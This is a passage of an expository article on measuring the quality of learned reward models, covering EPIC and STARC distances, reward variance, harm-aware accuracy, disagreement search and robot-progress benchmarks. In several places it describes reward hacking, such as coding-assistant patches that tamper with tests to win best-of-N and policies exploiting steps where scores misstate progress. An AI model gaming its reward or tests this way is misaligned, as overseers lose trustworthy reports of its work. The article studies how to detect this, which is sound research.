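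Mirage is a deliberately misleading reward function that the researchers built. It equals the true reward except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random actions and expert actions both rarely lead there, so the distance between Mirage and the true reward looked tiny until the test combined both kinds of behaviour. Ranking accuracy can miss such errors too, because no test can reveal an error in outcomes it doesn't include.

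The regret from optimising the wrong reward is at most a constant times its EPIC distance from the true reward. The constant is too large for this bound to predict the actual regret. It includes a factor for how well the test steps cover the policies' behaviour, which can reach 40,000 with only 100 states and 4 actions.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates a learned reward on random combinations of states. Many of these are impossible, so the reward model had no training data for them and its output there means little. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that EPIC can also assign a small distance to two reward functions that favor opposite actions. Suppose a deployment succeeds or fails by pure luck, and both functions give 100 for success and −100 for failure, but one adds 1 for a good patch and the other subtracts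 1. The luck dominates the correlation between them, so the EPIC distance is only about 0.005.

STARC removes the luck by averaging over what each action can lead to. One version replaces the reward for action a in state s with

E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where the average runs over the possible next states s′ and V is the expected return of some fixed policy. It then rescales the result to a standard size and measures the remaining difference. When a language model's whole answer counts as one action, the adjustment simply subtracts each prompt's average reward, which takes care of the constant that comparisons leave undetermined.

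The STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. It also bounds the worst-case regret from above and below. A small distance guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means that some change of policy would look like an improvement but cause a large loss. Both bounds are relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. Gleave and colleagues had argued that no distance could provide such a lower bound in every environment, since rewards can't matter where actions have no effect. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment, so a designer has to recompute the distance for the environment where the assistant will work.

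Across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. STARC distances are harder to estimate from samples. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a reward that differed only by shaping, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the opposite of the true reward was 1.71. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a designer could not have told from the 0.90 that the first reward was harmless.

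Both distances compare a learned reward with the true one, so they are mostly useful in benchmarks where a program computes the true reward. Elsewhere, the designer needs a substitute for the true reward. Gleave and colleagues suggest collecting a large set of labels once, fitting a reference reward to them and comparing every candidate with that reference. If the reference is within 0.05 of the true reward and a candidate is within 0.10 of the reference, the candidate is within 0.15 of the true reward. But establishing the 0.05 again requires true rewards, and a reference fitted to labels from misled reviewers would favour candidates that learned the same mistake.

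### Why a correct ranking can teach slowly

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two patches. One reward model scores them 0 and 1, and another scores them 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the patches correctly, so both have perfect accuracy. The variance of the reward is 0.25 under the first model and 0.000025 under the second. The initial policy gradient towards the better patch is proportional to the gap between the scores, so it is 100 times smaller with the second model.

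Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* As the reward variance falls, the training time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. For the two models in the example, this lower limit differs by a factor of about 22. The limit applies to the true reward as well as the proxy. Best-of-N is unaffected because it uses only the order of the rewards, which may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-N results so much better than reinforcement learning results.

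Multiplying the second model's scores by 100 would solve the problem in this example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of each group. The problem is harder to fix when most of a reward model's score range covers answers the policy never writes. Such a model may score a working patch far above gibberish but give two plausible patches nearly the same score. Because policies write different answers, a reward model that is useful for training one policy can be much less useful for training another.

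To test the theory, Razin and colleagues put several reward models on a common scale and used them to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They made one model perfectly accurate but gave it scores that were close together, and it raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on a standard dataset. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In the first couple of passes, training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner, and the true reward could fall.

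These correlations come from a handful of reward models, including an artificial one chosen to make the point, so the exact values mean little. High variance isn't enough either. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score for every policy, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

The experiment also indicates that a reward model's accuracy should be measured on the policy's own answers. A reward model trained on other models' answers ranked such answers correctly 76% of the time, but the policy's answers only 59% of the time. One trained on the policy's answers scored 63% and 66%, respectively. It produced a better policy even though it was less accurate on the standard dataset.

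### Errors that harm training and errors that help

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (April 2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues instead sort mistakes by their effect on reinforcement learning. In their simplest model, an answer's log odds rise at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, so they rise quickly only if the answer is both common and better than the policy's current average.

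| Answer | Mistake in its score | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Scores above the best answer | Harmful: training moves towards it |
| Bad but common | Scores above the policy's average and below the best answer | Harmful: training stalls around it |
| Not the best | Wrong score, still below the policy's average | Benign |
| Very rare | Any wrong score | Benign at first |
| Mediocre but common | Score too low | Beneficial: training doesn't stall around it |

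The last row is surprising because it shows that an error in the reward model can speed up training. Suppose 1% of the assistant's patches fix a bug completely and get a true reward of 1, 30% fix it partly and get 0.8, and the rest are useless and get −1. The average reward is −0.44. The push towards each kind of patch is its share of the patches multiplied by how far its reward is above the average. That is 0.01 × 1.44, or 0.014, for complete fixes and 0.30 × 1.24, or 0.37, for partial ones. Partial fixes therefore gain 26 times as fast and soon crowd out the complete ones. If the reward model wrongly gives partial fixes −1 as well, only complete fixes have an above-average reward, and the policy moves straight towards them. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large when complete fixes are rare enough at the start.

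Rubrics and unit tests often give partial credit, which can help or hurt training. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to obey two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half the reward for each sometimes taught the model only the easier one, while giving a reward only for meeting both taught it both. In other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed, so choosing between them requires checking what the policy can already do.

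A wrong score on a rare answer can be benign in a short training run but decide the outcome of a longer one. Under the proof, the error can be ignored only if the answer's initial probability is small compared with a quantity that shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Taking more samples has a similar effect. In the best-of-N example, test-tampering patches made up 1% of the output, which was harmless with one sample but disastrous with 256.

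Shang and colleagues turned the idea into a new metric, harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a wrong ranking as an error if every rejected answer scores below the average score of the policy's own answers. For example, if that average is 3 and the reward model gives the preferred answer 1 and the rejected one 2, the mistake doesn't count, because training will discourage both answers. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the gain with a gold reward model. The new metric usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy did. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

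Even so, every correlation stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a correlation of 0.4 can't be distinguished from zero. The division into harmful, benign and beneficial errors explains why accuracy predicts training results poorly, but nobody has turned it into a score that predicts them well.

### Searching for disagreement

Most answer pairs in a fixed test set don't help show which of two good reward models is better, because both models rank them correctly. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. If model A prefers the first answer by 0.6 on a common scale and model B prefers the second by 0.5, the discrepancy is 1.1. An AI judge then decides which model was right, and a Bradley–Terry fit to the results ranks the reward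 models.

This took 450 judgements for ten reward models, 1,000 prompts and five answers per prompt, compared with 10,000 for judging every pair. The rankings were much more stable across repeated runs than those from randomly chosen pairs. They also looked very different from the rankings on *RewardBench 2*. The Skywork model that scored 84.1 on that benchmark came last of the ten and agreed with the judge on only 24.9% of its disputed pairs, while an older and larger Skywork model came first with 91.6%.

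The method deliberately selects cases in which one of the models is probably wrong, so the 24.9% does not estimate ordinary accuracy. The result could also reflect the judge's taste, since some reward models in the published examples favored short answers where the judge favored more depth. However, three researchers who checked 200 of the pairs agreed with the judge 94.5% of the time, so its preferences were at least not unique to it. The way scores are scaled may matter more. The method stretches each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, so one extreme score compresses the gaps between all of that model's other scores, and the selected pairs will tend to be ones where the opposing model is confident.

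Like an ensemble, a search for disagreement misses any error that all the models share.

### Rewards that must be withdrawn

A robot can put books on a shelf and then knock the shelf over, and a coding assistant can fix a bug and then break the same function ten steps later. If the reward model still assigns full progress after the damage, the agent gains no reward by repairing it. Testing for this error requires attempts in which success is reached and then lost, which are rare in the usual data because most recorded demonstrations succeed.

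Liang, Lin and colleagues collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks for *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (November 2026). Annotators marked when each part of a task was completed or undone, so the correct reward can fall as well as rise. The test emphasizes four situations: the robot makes the right motion without the right effect, it puts an object in the wrong place, it loses progress it had made, or the camera doesn't show the decisive moment.

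None of the 27 evaluators tracked declines reliably. When OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol watched a video in sequence, 74% of the declines it reported were real, but it detected only 24% of those that happened. Most specialised reward models detected more declines but also raised many false alarms. Evaluators detected a dropped object more readily than a wrong placement, which looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. None had a way to report that the camera view was insufficient, and many reported progress even when the view showed nothing relevant.

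The usual metric measures the correlation between predicted progress and elapsed time in successful attempts, so a model can score well while missing most declines in the task state. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignores the video and reads a clock, and it scored a perfect 1.0, higher than every evaluator. A specialised model called RoboReward scored 0.81 but detected only 4% of the declines. Accuracy is also misleading because the task state rises in about nine of ten changes. Always answering "progress" would be right about 90% of the time, while the most accurate evaluator was right 86.5% of the time.

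RoboReward was still useful for ranking finished attempts. Its top-rated tenth contained about twice as many complete successes as a random selection. Ranking requires only a sensible final score, whereas a policy trained on step-by-step rewards can learn to exploit any step where the score doesn't reflect progress on the task. A reward model therefore needs to be more accurate the more strongly it is optimised against.

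### A sequence of checks

These results suggest testing candidates in order of cost, and using each check to reject reward models instead of to approve them. For the coding assistant, the sequence could look like this:

1. Let the policy that is about to be trained write several patches for each of a random sample of its training bugs, and run the end-to-end test on them. Compute ranking accuracy within each bug, and compare candidates on their weakest type of bug as well as their average.
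2. On the same patches, put all candidates on a common scale and measure how much each one's scores vary within a bug. This needs no new labels. A candidate that barely separates the policy's patches will teach slowly even if its order is right.
3. Buy tests for the patches on which the candidates disagree most. Add cases built to separate success from its usual signs, such as a patch that tampers with the tests or a fix that a later edit undoes. Score everything with a trivial rule too, such as patch length or number of steps, and reject any candidate that can't beat it.
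4. Run best-of-N with growing N and test the winners. Fifty bugs at N = 1, 8 and 64 take 150 tests, or $75,000, and no training. If the success rate falls while the scores rise, reinforcement learning will probably find the same errors.
5. Train briefly on the one or two remaining candidates with the intended algorithm, and buy true rewards at intervals along the way.

The last step is the only one that tests the reward model, the policy and the algorithm together, so a limited budget should leave enough for it. It also needs bugs that the earlier steps did not use. Otherwise, the candidate may have survived only because it happened to do well on those bugs.
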